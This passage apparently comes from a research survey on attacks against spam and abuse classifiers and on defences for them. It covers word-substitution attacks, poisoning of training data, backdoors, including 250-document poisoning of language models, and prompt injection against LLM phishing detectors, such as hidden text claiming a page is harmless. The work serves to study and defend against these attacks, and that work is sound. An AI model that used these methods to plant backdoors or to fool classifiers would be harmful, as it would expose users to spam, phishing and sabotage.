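PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, as Karlberger and colleagues did. TextFooler uses the 50 closest words in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. BAE hides the word and uses BERT to predict words that could fill the gap, which helps when the original has several meanings. For "The restaurant service was poor", a list of synonyms might include "broke", while a model that uses the whole sentence is more likely to predict "terrible". But a word that fits the gap can still reverse the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", for which BERT may predict "bad".

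BAE therefore depends heavily on the third step. BAE and TextFooler both require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. They also turn the original and altered sentences into vectors and reject the replacement if the vectors are too far apart. TextAttack's version of PWWS only blocks changes to common function words and repeat changes to the same word.

A looser filter can make an attack appear more successful. On short film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues removed the check on sentence similarity, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but the replacements included "diction" for "expressive". Even with the check, TextFooler sometimes chose the wrong sense of a word, replacing "shows the ransom money" with "testify the ransom money".

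Across five collections of reviews and news, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86–98% to 7–19% by changing 6–22% of the words. It needed an average of 166 queries for a short film review and 4,403 for a long news article. The attack depended on ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues instead chose the same share of words at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short reviews correctly.

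Two of their other findings suggest that these rates overstate the danger to a spam filter. In the fake news task, it was easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake but much harder to make it label a fake one as real, which is closer to what an attacker needs to get harmful text through. The altered texts also transferred poorly between classifiers. A second model correctly classified 75 to 90% of the long film reviews that had fooled the first, so an attacker who can't query the target would often fail.

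Garg and Ramakrishnan compared BAE with TextFooler on seven collections. When BAE could only replace words, it was stronger than TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests on older types of neural network but weaker in six of seven on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT may be less sensitive to the replacements because the classifier and the program that generated them started from the same trained model. BAE was stronger on every collection when it could also insert a word beside each replacement. That version is partly an attack by added words, although it chooses them to fit the sentence.

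Results for the same program can differ widely between studies, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. For example, TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on short film reviews in one of these studies and 30.7% in the other.

### Attacks that change a single word

Many successful attacks change only one word, although their methods allow more. When Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, 49% of TextFooler's successes and 67% of BAE's changed a single word. The same words also kept recurring. For example, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology news.

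Xu and colleagues define a word's flip capability, κ(w), as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when w replaces one of their words, in whichever position works best. A classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all pairs of a sentence and a word for which no position changes the label. For a vocabulary V, the two are related by

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

Suppose the small filter has to classify three spam messages, "free prize click", "free click" and "click", and the attacker can use only "meeting" or "award". Replacing "free" with "meeting" gets the second message through, since the ratio is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and replacing "click" with "meeting" gets the third through. "Meeting" can't lower the ratio of the first message below 8, so its κ is 2/3. "Award" gets only the third message through, so its κ is 1/3, and ρ is 1/2. κ doesn't take account of meaning, so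 "meeting click" counts as a success even though it no longer offers anything.

In the experiments, 95% of words had a κ of at least 6.5%. Testing every word in every position would have been impractical, because 30,000 words and 10,000 sentences of 30 words each would require 9 billion trials. Xu and colleagues instead hid each word of a sentence in turn and used the classifier's gradient to estimate the effect of putting any other word in its place. They then tested only the most promising replacements, so their values of κ are lower bounds.

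Their attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one in every position. From the versions that change the label, it picks one that is fluent and close to the original. It succeeded on 93.5% of the film reviews and 82.7% of a collection of news items, compared with 72.4% and 65.2% for TextFooler. Finding the 50 words requires white-box access, but an insider could leak the list to people without it.

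The attacker chooses these 50 words for their effect on the classifier, much as a spammer chooses good words. But each one replaces a word in the message without being a synonym for it, so whether the meaning survives depends on which word it replaces.

### Paraphrase and rewriting by language models

All these programs keep most of the original sentence, but a paraphrase attack rewords all of it. The attacker then keeps a version that the classifier accepts. Early systems were limited. One rephrased sentences to follow a chosen grammatical pattern, and another derived general rewriting rules from paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. *Text-CRS* notes that such attacks have difficulty preserving the original meaning.

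A large language model can rewrite more freely and revise its attempts. The attacker gives it the message and the classifier's response, asks for another version, and repeats this until one gets past the classifier. A separate check should confirm that the new version still serves the same purpose.

In the small filter, a rewritten offer can avoid "free", "prize" and "click" and include "attached" and "regards" where an ordinary letter would have them. If "attached" and "regards" are its only listed words, its ratio is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a spam probability of about 4%. The good words lower the score without forming a conspicuous block that a defender could detect. With machine-written phishing mail, the attacker may not need an original message to rewrite.

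Jian and colleagues used a model to rewrite harmful Chinese posts, and 80.3% of the posts got past moderation. They used the same model to judge whether the harm was still recognisable, so some of these successes might not have passed an independent check.

*Text-CRS* used a different model, ChatGPT, as a judge. The researchers showed it successful attacks that had changed, moved, added or removed words, and asked whether each altered text was similar in meaning to the original. It answered yes for an average of 73%. For TextFooler, the share was 58% on news items and 85% on long film reviews. The researchers call this a "deception rate", but ChatGPT was not deceived if the meaning really was preserved. The texts it rejected may be a bigger concern for anyone counting successful attacks, because their meaning may have changed.

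### Encoding synonyms

A filter can treat a word and its synonym replacement as the same word, though it can't restore the original. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* places an encoder before the classifier that gives each group of synonyms a single code. The encoder goes through the dictionary in order from most to least common word. A word without a code takes that of its closest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. The encoder then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. The classifier trains on the encoded text.

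Suppose the small filter merges "free" with "complimentary", "prize" with "award" and "click" with "press". If no training message contains both words of a pair, their counts add up, and the merged ratios are about 7.2, 2.4 and 2.7. "Free prize click" and "complimentary award press" both score about 47, and the filter blocks both. But a colleague's note about a "press award", which used to score 0.4, now scores 6.5, so the filter blocks it too.

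The loss was much smaller in the experiments. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a convolutional network on long film reviews, before and after a PWWS attack. Convolutional networks are an older type of model that responds to short runs of words.

| Defence | Convolutional network, no attack | Convolutional network, PWWS | BERT, no attack | BERT, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 4.4% | 92.3% | 40.7% |
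| Adversarial training | 89.1% | 5.3% | 92.5% | 52.2% |
| Interval bounds | 78.6% | 72.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Synonym encoding | 86.8% | 71.1% | 89.5% | 89.3% |

Synonym encoding made BERT almost immune to the attack and lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than three percentage points. However, the attacks and the defence used synonyms from the same word vectors. An attacker who used a different thesaurus, or used BERT to suggest words, could choose replacements outside the defence's synonym groups. Larger groups would cover more of these replacements but would also merge words that aren't synonyms. Merging such words is probably riskier in abuse detection than in film reviews, since an insult and a neutral word for the same group of people may be close in meaning but very different in effect.

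Adversarial training helped little here. The researchers added altered versions of only 10% of the training texts because the attack programs are slow, and they suggest that this was too few. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, its accuracy on attacked short film reviews rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%, though TextFooler then had to change more words.

### Guarantees against word changes

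Both these defences can fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness aims to prove that no attack within stated limits can change the label. One method, the interval bounds in the table, calculates the range of outputs the network could give if an attacker replaced any of the words with any listed synonyms. Training then pushes even the worst case towards the right class. The estimated range tends to be too wide, which reduces accuracy on ordinary text. The method also takes a lot of computation for large networks, so the researchers left it out of their BERT tests.

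*Text-CRS* uses randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It makes many randomly altered copies of a message, classifies each one and chooses the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a limited change to the message can't alter the outcome. *Text-CRS* has a separate guarantee for each of four types of edit.

| Edit | Random changes to the copies | What the guarantee limits |
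|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Swaps words for synonyms, favouring close ones | The sum of the replacements' ranks |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | The total distance that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffles all the words and adds noise to their vectors | Total movement, and the distance between old and new vectors |
| Deletion | Shuffles all the words and blanks some out | Total movement, and the number of words removed |

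For synonym replacement, rank 1 is a word's closest synonym, rank 2 the next closest, and so on. Let p_A be the lowest plausible share of the copies that receive the winning label, and p_B the highest plausible share for the runner-up. The label is certain not to change if the ranks add up to no more than

R = max{ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε), −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/ε}

where a smaller ε means that the copies draw on more synonyms. With 250 synonyms, ε is 0.02. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, R is about 195.6, enough to replace 48 words with their fourth-closest synonyms. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, R falls to about 80.

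For deletion, a radius of 2 means that an attacker may remove two words. The guarantee for insertion is harder to interpret because it limits distances between vectors rather than the number of words. At a radius of 2, it covered only about 11% of random choices from the 50 closest words in BERT's vocabulary. Good words can be well outside that radius, so the guarantee offers little protection against a spammer who adds them freely.

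Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee. It averaged 90.2% with the best setting for each combination of edit, classifier and collection, compared with 91.2% ordinary accuracy for the unprotected classifiers. That average does not show how large a change the guarantee covers. Certified accuracy falls as the guarantee is required to cover larger changes (a larger radius), and eventually reaches zero.

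The method also requires far more computation than a mail service could do for every message. The researchers classified about 100,000 altered copies of each text to estimate the shares with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers only the label, so if a permitted replacement reverses the meaning of a message, the classifier will still keep the original label, which is now wrong. A full paraphrase can change nearly every word and the word order, which will often take it outside the certified limits.

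## Poisoning the training data and changing its labels

A robustness guarantee applies to a classifier that has already been trained. A poisoning attack tampers with the data the classifier learns from, so it may misjudge messages that nobody has altered. Two changes to the small filter show how this works.

In the first case, a spammer sends 100 new messages that contain "meeting", and the filter's owner labels them as spam and retrains the filter. "Meeting" then occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages and still in 50 of 1,000 ham messages, so its likelihood ratio rises from 0.2 to 2. The word changes from evidence of ham to evidence of spam, although every label is correct.

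In the second case, someone takes 100 of the spam messages that contain "free" and relabels them as ham. The word now occurs in 100 of the 900 messages labelled spam and 120 of the 1,100 labelled ham. Its ratio falls from 10 to about 1.02, so the filter has almost lost one of its two strongest signs of spam.

The first attack makes the filter more likely to block legitimate mail, and anyone who can send email can attempt it. The second lets spam through, but the attacker needs some influence over the labels.

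### Ways into the training data

*Man vs. Machine* (2014) points out that attackers can use the periodic retraining described earlier to pollute the training data. This is the easiest way to poison the data. On a mail service, attackers only have to send messages and wait for the classifier to be retrained on them.

Users' reports supply labels as well as text. If a service treats every click on "report spam" as a label, someone with many accounts can report a competitor's newsletter as spam or mark their own spam as legitimate. Attackers can also influence labels through moderators. If a website trains its abuse detector on the comments its moderators removed, a group that floods the moderators with complaints about harmless comments may get some of them removed, and those comments are then falsely labelled as abuse in the training data.

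Outsiders can also alter public datasets. Some very large ones list web addresses instead of storing the content, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. *SAGE* (2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M this way. That is 40,000 items in a collection of 400 million.

Small businesses often lack the data or computing power to train their own filter, so they may download a finished model or pay another company to train one. A dishonest supplier then controls the text, the labels and the training itself.

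Poisoning attacks occur outside the laboratory. Bursztein (2018), who researched online abuse at Google, reported that the most common type he and his colleagues saw was "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects.

### The attack on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues worked out the first kind of attack in detail for SpamBayes. They assume that the attacker can get some email into the filter's training data, which they call the contamination assumption. They also restrict the attacker to choosing the body of each email, not its headers, and assume that the filter always learns the attack emails as spam. They expect that an attacker who could get emails labelled as ham would be more dangerous.

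The attacker aims to make the filter block legitimate mail. If it blocks enough, users will turn it off or search their spam folders for lost messages, and either way they see more spam. The attacker may instead want the filter to block a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

SpamBayes first gives each token w a raw spam score:

P_S(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

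N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those emails that contain w. P_S(w) is the likelihood ratio r on a different scale, since P_S(w) = r/(1 + r). In the small filter, "free" would score 0.91 and "meeting" 0.17.

The filter then adjusts the score according to how often it has seen the token:

f(w) = [s/(s + N(w))] · x + [N(w)/(s + N(w))] · P_S(w)

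Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w, x is the score the filter assumes for an unknown token, and s is the weight of that assumption. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that appears in one spam email and no ham scores 0.75, and after ten such emails it scores 0.95. An attacker can therefore change the score of a rare word, such as the name of a small company, with only a few messages.

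To score a whole email E, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent tests:

I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2

H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

In the second formula, n is the number of tokens used and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S(E) is H(E) with f(w) replaced by 1 − f(w). H is close to 1 when the tokens look like spam and S is close to 1 when they look like ham, so I ranges from 0 for clear ham to 1 for clear spam.

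Suppose the small filter used these formulas without the adjustment for rare words. "Meeting agenda attached" would score 0.06, clearly ham. If a spammer then got 100 messages containing all three words into the training data, "meeting" would rise to 0.67 and "agenda" to 0.79. "Attached" would rise to 0.44, so the filter would ignore it. The same message would now score 0.81, and SpamBayes would label it "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider this nearly as bad for the user as labelling it spam, because someone still has to check unsure messages by hand.

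### Why more words never hurt the attacker

Nelson and colleagues ask which words an attacker should put in an attack email to make the next legitimate message score as high as possible. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An extra word therefore either helps the attacker or has no effect.

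The best attack email depends on what the attacker knows about the victim's mail. An attacker who knows nothing would ideally include every possible word, and a "dictionary attack" approximates this by including an entire dictionary. If the attacker knows the exact target message, the email needs only the words in that message and can be much shorter. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. In the bidding example, the attacker could use the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees.

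Nelson and colleagues tested both attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the Enron mail. For the dictionary attack, they used either 98,568 words from an English spelling dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet posts. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings that people use in real email. With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails were enough to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They conclude that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter at that point.

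The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as the paper acknowledges, because each attack email was very long. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, those built from the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and those built from the dictionary contained 7 times as many. More than 85% of the text the filter learned from therefore came from the attacker. A limit on message size would stop this version of the attack, but the attacker could split the list across a larger number of shorter emails.

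The focused attack doesn't have this weakness. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. They added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000, which is 6% of its size, though they report 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words but added only 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

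Partial guesses worked because the scores of the guessed words rose sharply, while those of the other words fell slightly. The small filter behaves the same way. If the 100 new spam messages contain "meeting" but not "agenda", the ratio of "meeting" rises tenfold, while that of "agenda" falls only from 0.2 to 0.18 because the total number of spam messages has grown.

When the paper appeared, Mason (2008) replied in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that it was very similar to a 2004 technical report and that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks. One possible reason is that most spammers want to sell something, and a dictionary attack brings them no customers until the victims give up on their filters. The focused attack suits a commercial rival or someone with a grudge, who may send too few messages for anyone to notice.

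Spam filters that use other evidence besides word scores, as SpamAssassin does, are harder to disable. According to *Attacks against machine learning an overview*, Gmail combined a reputation system with a linear classifier, a neural classifier and other techniques. Poisoned training data that ruins the word scores may not affect the sender's reputation.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, tests each message before the filter learns from it:

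1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training pool, and another 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare their mistakes on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat this five times with different samples, and reject the new message if on average it does too much harm.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on seven versions of the dictionary attack and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each test, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two numbers caught all the attack emails without rejecting any ordinary spam.

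The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow for such a small test. An attacker might stay below the cut-off by dividing the dictionary among many emails so that each does less harm. RONI also failed to detect the focused attack, because it can only measure harm to messages the filter's owner already has, and a focused attack harms one that has not yet arrived.

The second defence keeps the poisoned scores but moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even after the attack. The owner trains a filter on half of the training data, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

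g(t) = N_S,<(t) / (N_S,<(t) + N_H,>(t))

where N_S,<(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and N_H,>(t) is the number of ham messages that score above it. The lower threshold is the point where g(t) is 0.05, and the upper one is where it is 0.95. A looser version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled ham as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. Users would still have had to sort the spam by hand, which is largely what the attacker wanted.

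### Wrong labels

Label flipping, or changing training labels, requires access to the labeling process. An attacker might have this access as a paid annotator, a dishonest employee or a user whose reports the service trusts. Inserting a made-up reviewer's verdict into a message is a different attack because it doesn't change any training labels.

The damage depends on which labels the attacker changes. The table shows the effect of relabelling 100 of the small filter's 1,000 spam messages as ham. In the second row, the 100 messages are typical spam. In the last row, all 100 contain "free", 40 also contain "prize" and 80 also contain "click".

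| Messages relabelled as ham | "free" | "prize" | "click" | Ratio of "free prize click" | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 4 | 400 | 99.75% |
| 100 at random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 95 | 99% |
| 100 with "free" only | 1.02 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 61 | 98.4% |
| 100 with "free", many with the other words | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 11% |

Randomly mislabeling 10% of the spam hardly affects the filter's decision. Such errors resemble the ordinary mistakes of careless users, which filters have to tolerate anyway. Removing only the evidence from "free" isn't enough to change the decision either. The spammer succeeds by mislabeling messages that resemble the one they want to send, which makes the filter treat "prize" and "click" as signs of legitimate mail.

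False labels are easier to find than poison with correct labels. Anyone who rereads the 100 messages will see that they are spam. *SAGE* notes that a clean-label attack passes an inspection that would expose a flipped label at once. The SpamBayes attacks are clean-label in this sense, since their emails are correctly labeled as spam. An inspector would find the content of a dictionary email odd, but a focused email might look like any other spam.

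### False spam reports on social networks

*SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of poisoning on a spam detector that learns from public complaints. The system searches Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo for posts with screenshots of spam text messages, and extracts the text. It collected 76,577 messages from 60,941 accounts. A BERT detector trained on these and other data caught 99.5% of spam.

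Anyone can post a false complaint, and the attacker doesn't need to know who is collecting complaints. The researchers assumed an attacker with up to several hundred accounts and considered it practical to poison at most 5% of the spam examples. If each account posted at the average rate, an attacker would need about 600 of them to supply 1% of the collection.

In the first test, the false complaints were harmless tweets labelled as spam.

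| Share of spam examples that are false | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 6.8% |
| 45% | 97.9% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 25.8% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 33.9% |

The detector withstood a surprising amount of poisoned data, but this result may overstate its robustness. The false examples were tweets, while the detector was meant to judge text messages, and the network may have learned to tell the two apart. Harmless text messages reported as spam might have done more damage.

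In the second test, the attacker targeted one organisation by inserting a brand name, such as "google", at a random point in each harmless tweet before reporting it as spam. With only 1% of the spam examples poisoned, the detector blocked up to 54% of harmless test messages containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With more than 15% poisoned, it blocked nearly all of them. Li and colleagues call this a "reverse backdoor" because it blocks someone's legitimate messages instead of letting the attacker's through.

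The third test inserted the brand name into real spam, which kept its correct label. This attack also worked well at practical levels of poisoning, and it reduced overall accuracy slightly less than the version with false labels. It is essentially the same as the "meeting" attack on the small filter, with a brand name as the good word.

SpamDam suggests using a list of brand names to clean the reports before training. That would make it harder to detect phishing messages that impersonate a bank, since they use the bank's name. If the cleaning removed the name, the detector would lose a real clue along with the false one.

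### Backdoors

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in training and later adds it to any message that has to get through. You, in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing*, describes the two requirements formally. A classifier f̃ learns from the clean data together with poisoned examples that all contain a trigger τ and carry a target label y*. It should then give

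- f̃(x*) = y* for any text x* that contains τ, whatever else it says
- f̃(x) = y, the correct label, for any text x without τ

The second requirement keeps the attack hidden. Random label flipping makes a classifier worse in general, which its owner may notice, but a backdoored classifier still does well on ordinary tests.

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the small filter. Suppose the attacker adds a phrase of three otherwise unknown words to 20 typical spam messages and gets those messages relabelled as ham. With the smoothing described earlier, each of the three words has a ratio of about 0.05. "Free prize click" on its own still has a ratio of about 270, so the filter blocks it. With the phrase added, the ratio drops to 0.03 and the message passes. The ratio drops this far because naive Bayes counts the same evidence three times, once for each word. A single new word would have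 lowered it only to about 14.

In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) planted a similar phrase in a neural filter. A BadNet is a network that its supplier has deliberately trained to misbehave. Roychoudhury and Veldanda trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, on emails from the public SpamAssassin collection. After removing empty emails, they had 1,045 spam and 4,031 ham. They added a quotation to the end of 10% of the training spam, roughly 70 emails, and changed those labels to ham. People often end emails with a quotation, so a recipient would have little reason to be suspicious.

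Each of two experiments used a different quotation as the trigger. The backdoored filters let through 100% and 99.4% of spam that ended with the chosen quotation. On ordinary mail they were 97.9% accurate, slightly better than filters trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested one on normal mail would not have noticed the backdoor.

The quotations had some effect even without poisoning. Clean filters missed about 6% and 9% of ordinary spam, but 12% and 25% of the same spam with the quotation added. The quotations were therefore already weak good words, and training on poisoned data made them decisive.

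Such a trigger leaves the wording of the offer intact, so the attack only corrupts features. Paraphrase attacks are harder to classify because their trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style. The attacker must rewrite each message to activate the backdoor, so the attack both distorts the message's content and exploits what the classifier has learned.

### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker without access to the labels can add the trigger to messages that already belong to the target class. This works just as well against the small filter, because Naive Bayes counts every word separately, even when the other words already explain the label. If the trigger's three unknown words appear in 20 correctly labeled ham messages, each has a ratio of about 0.05, and "free prize click" passes the filter with the trigger added.

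Adding a trigger to correctly labelled ham is less effective against neural classifiers. A network can usually classify a ham message from the rest of its text, so learning the trigger would barely improve its predictions. If the trigger appears in spam falsely labelled as ham, nothing else in the text indicates that label, so the network has to use the trigger to predict it.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* compared poisoned examples that had false labels with ones that had correct labels, using a rare string of letters as the trigger and BERT as the classifier. An attack succeeded if BERT gave the target label to a test example from another class that contained the trigger. With false labels, fewer than 300 poisoned examples brought the success rate to 100% on film reviews, sentence pairs and Enron spam. With correct labels, the attack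 required nearly 3,000 examples on film reviews, 1,500 on sentence pairs and more than 10,000 on Enron spam. The extra ham messages unbalanced the Enron training data so much that accuracy on normal mail fell from 99.4% to 52.5%, a drop anyone would notice.

As an alternative, the study added the trigger to the altered examples described earlier, which have correct labels but which a model mistakes for the other class. In one film review, changing "extravagant" to "extreme" was enough to make a model misclassify it. The trigger is then again the best predictor of the label. This attack needed about a fifth as many examples as the plain clean-label attack, close to the number needed with false labels. The attacker can prepare the examples using a different model and let the victim's own annotators label them correctly.

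The study then tested defences that do not require trusted data. The table shows some of its results for the Enron filter.

| Defence | Accuracy, false labels | Attack success, false labels | Accuracy, altered text with correct labels | Attack success, altered text with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Remove rare, unexpected words | 65.8% | 21.5% | 66.4% | 23.1% |
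| Paraphrase the training text | 96.7% | 19.4% | 96.0% | 24.6% |
| Combine 100 separately trained models | 96.7% | 11.8% | 96.2% | 11.3% |

The last method divides the training data among the models, so each poisoned example can influence only one of them. It was the most effective, but it requires 100 models instead of one, and more than a tenth of the triggered spam still got through. Accuracy also fell by about three percentage points, a considerable loss for a mail filter. The defences worked about as well when the labels were correct, which suggests that they mostly disrupt the trigger itself.

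### How few examples a language model needs

The percentage of poisoned messages can be a misleading measure of poisoning because it depends on the amount of clean data. If the small filter had 100 times as much training data, with the same word frequencies, 100 new spam messages would raise the ratio of "meeting" only from 0.2 to 0.22. But 20 relabelled messages with a three-word trigger would work as well as before, because no clean message contains those words to dilute their effect.

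Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in language models. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

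Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeable damage, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200.

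The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

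This second result is closer to the case of a spam or abuse detector, which a company may build by fine-tuning a general model. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning arguably the more accessible target because the datasets are smaller and an attacker needs less data to influence the model. But none of these backdoors produced a false "ham" or "acceptable" label. The nearest example Souly and colleagues cite is an earlier attack on T5, a smaller model, where 100 poisoned examples were enough to make it treat chosen phrases as negative.

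The figure of 250 also warrants caution. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and didn't check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, points out that developers now train on trillions of tokens and that researchers have hardly studied poisoning at that scale. Its developers put harmless triggers in their own training data so that others could study the problem.

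Tang and Li trained their spam filters on one collection of messages and tested them on another, without planting anything. They describe this experiment as data poisoning, but it measures how a filter performs on unfamiliar mail, so their study is not evidence about poisoning.

### Finding the poison

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups the defences by when they act. Before training, a defender can remove suspicious examples. During training, the defender can favour examples that seem reliable or limit the influence of the others. Afterwards, the defender can use a small set of clean examples to help detect a poisoned model or retrain it to behave normally. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists RONI, searches for outliers and training guided by a small trusted dataset among the known methods.

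Removing poison before training is the most direct approach, but it depends on the poison looking unusual, as an email containing 90,000 dictionary words would. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a collection of mathematics problems and set several detectors to flag the most unusual 2%. The best detector had an F1 of 0.378 and still missed most of the poison.

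Some poison may have no visible sign. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text doesn't mention the trait. Their attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They report that even a defender who knew exactly how the poison was made could not filter it out. They therefore recommend also examining the trained model's internals and testing its behaviour before use.

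## Text addressed to a language-model classifier

An attacker who can't influence a language model's training may still be able to tell it what to decide. For content moderation, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the combined input of operator and attacker as

q = concat(Instruction; Policy; Content)

and the model computes P(y | q), the probability of each label y given all of q. The attacker writes only the content, but the label depends on the entire string. The headings that separate its parts are also just text, which an attacker can imitate. Vassilev and colleagues trace indirect prompt injection to this mixing of instructions and data in a single channel.

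Text added to a message can still act as statistical evidence, as good words do. With a language model, it can also act as an instruction about what to answer, or as testimony about the message, such as a claim that a security team has already checked it.

Neither works on the small filter. If a spammer follows "free prize click" with a sentence claiming that the offer is genuine, and none of the words in that sentence are in the table, the likelihood ratio stays at 400. Good words do lower it, whatever they mean together. With a language model, one sentence may reverse the decision without containing any words typical of legitimate mail. It may also backfire, since a demand to be classified as safe is unusual in an honest email.

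### Injection against phishing-site detectors

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested prompt injection on language models that detect phishing websites. Its attacker controls the whole site, including its address, source code and images, but can only make changes that keep the phishing page working and that visitors won't notice.

The attack exploits a "perceptual asymmetry" between the visitor, who sees only the displayed page, and the detector, which receives the HTML source, a screenshot and the address. Text in a source comment or an invisible element therefore reaches the detector but not the visitor. Tiny or very faint text is visible, but few people would notice it.

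Koide and colleagues distinguish five techniques. The attacker can claim that the page is harmless, for example because it belongs to a research project or a security course, or give the model a different role with weaker standards. With the other three, the attacker tries to prevent a usable verdict by provoking a refusal, changing the output format or demanding so much text that the model reaches its limit.

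The main test used imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. The researchers made 2,000 versions of these pages by inserting each of 25 messages in each of eight places, one at a time. Without the messages, every model classified all ten pages as phishing in each of five trials. The table shows the attack success rates with a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt that lists what to inspect, and the researchers' defence, InjectDefuser.

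| Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

These rates count every output except a valid phishing verdict, including refusals and malformed answers as well as pages the model classified as legitimate. That makes sense for an automated system that can't continue without a verdict. But an operator who blocked every page without a valid verdict would stop some of these attacks.

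Falsely claiming that the page was harmless was the most effective technique. With the minimal prompt, it succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Koide and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to treat such claims as evidence of legitimacy. These claims are harder to exclude than commands because a detector has to consider a page's description of itself.

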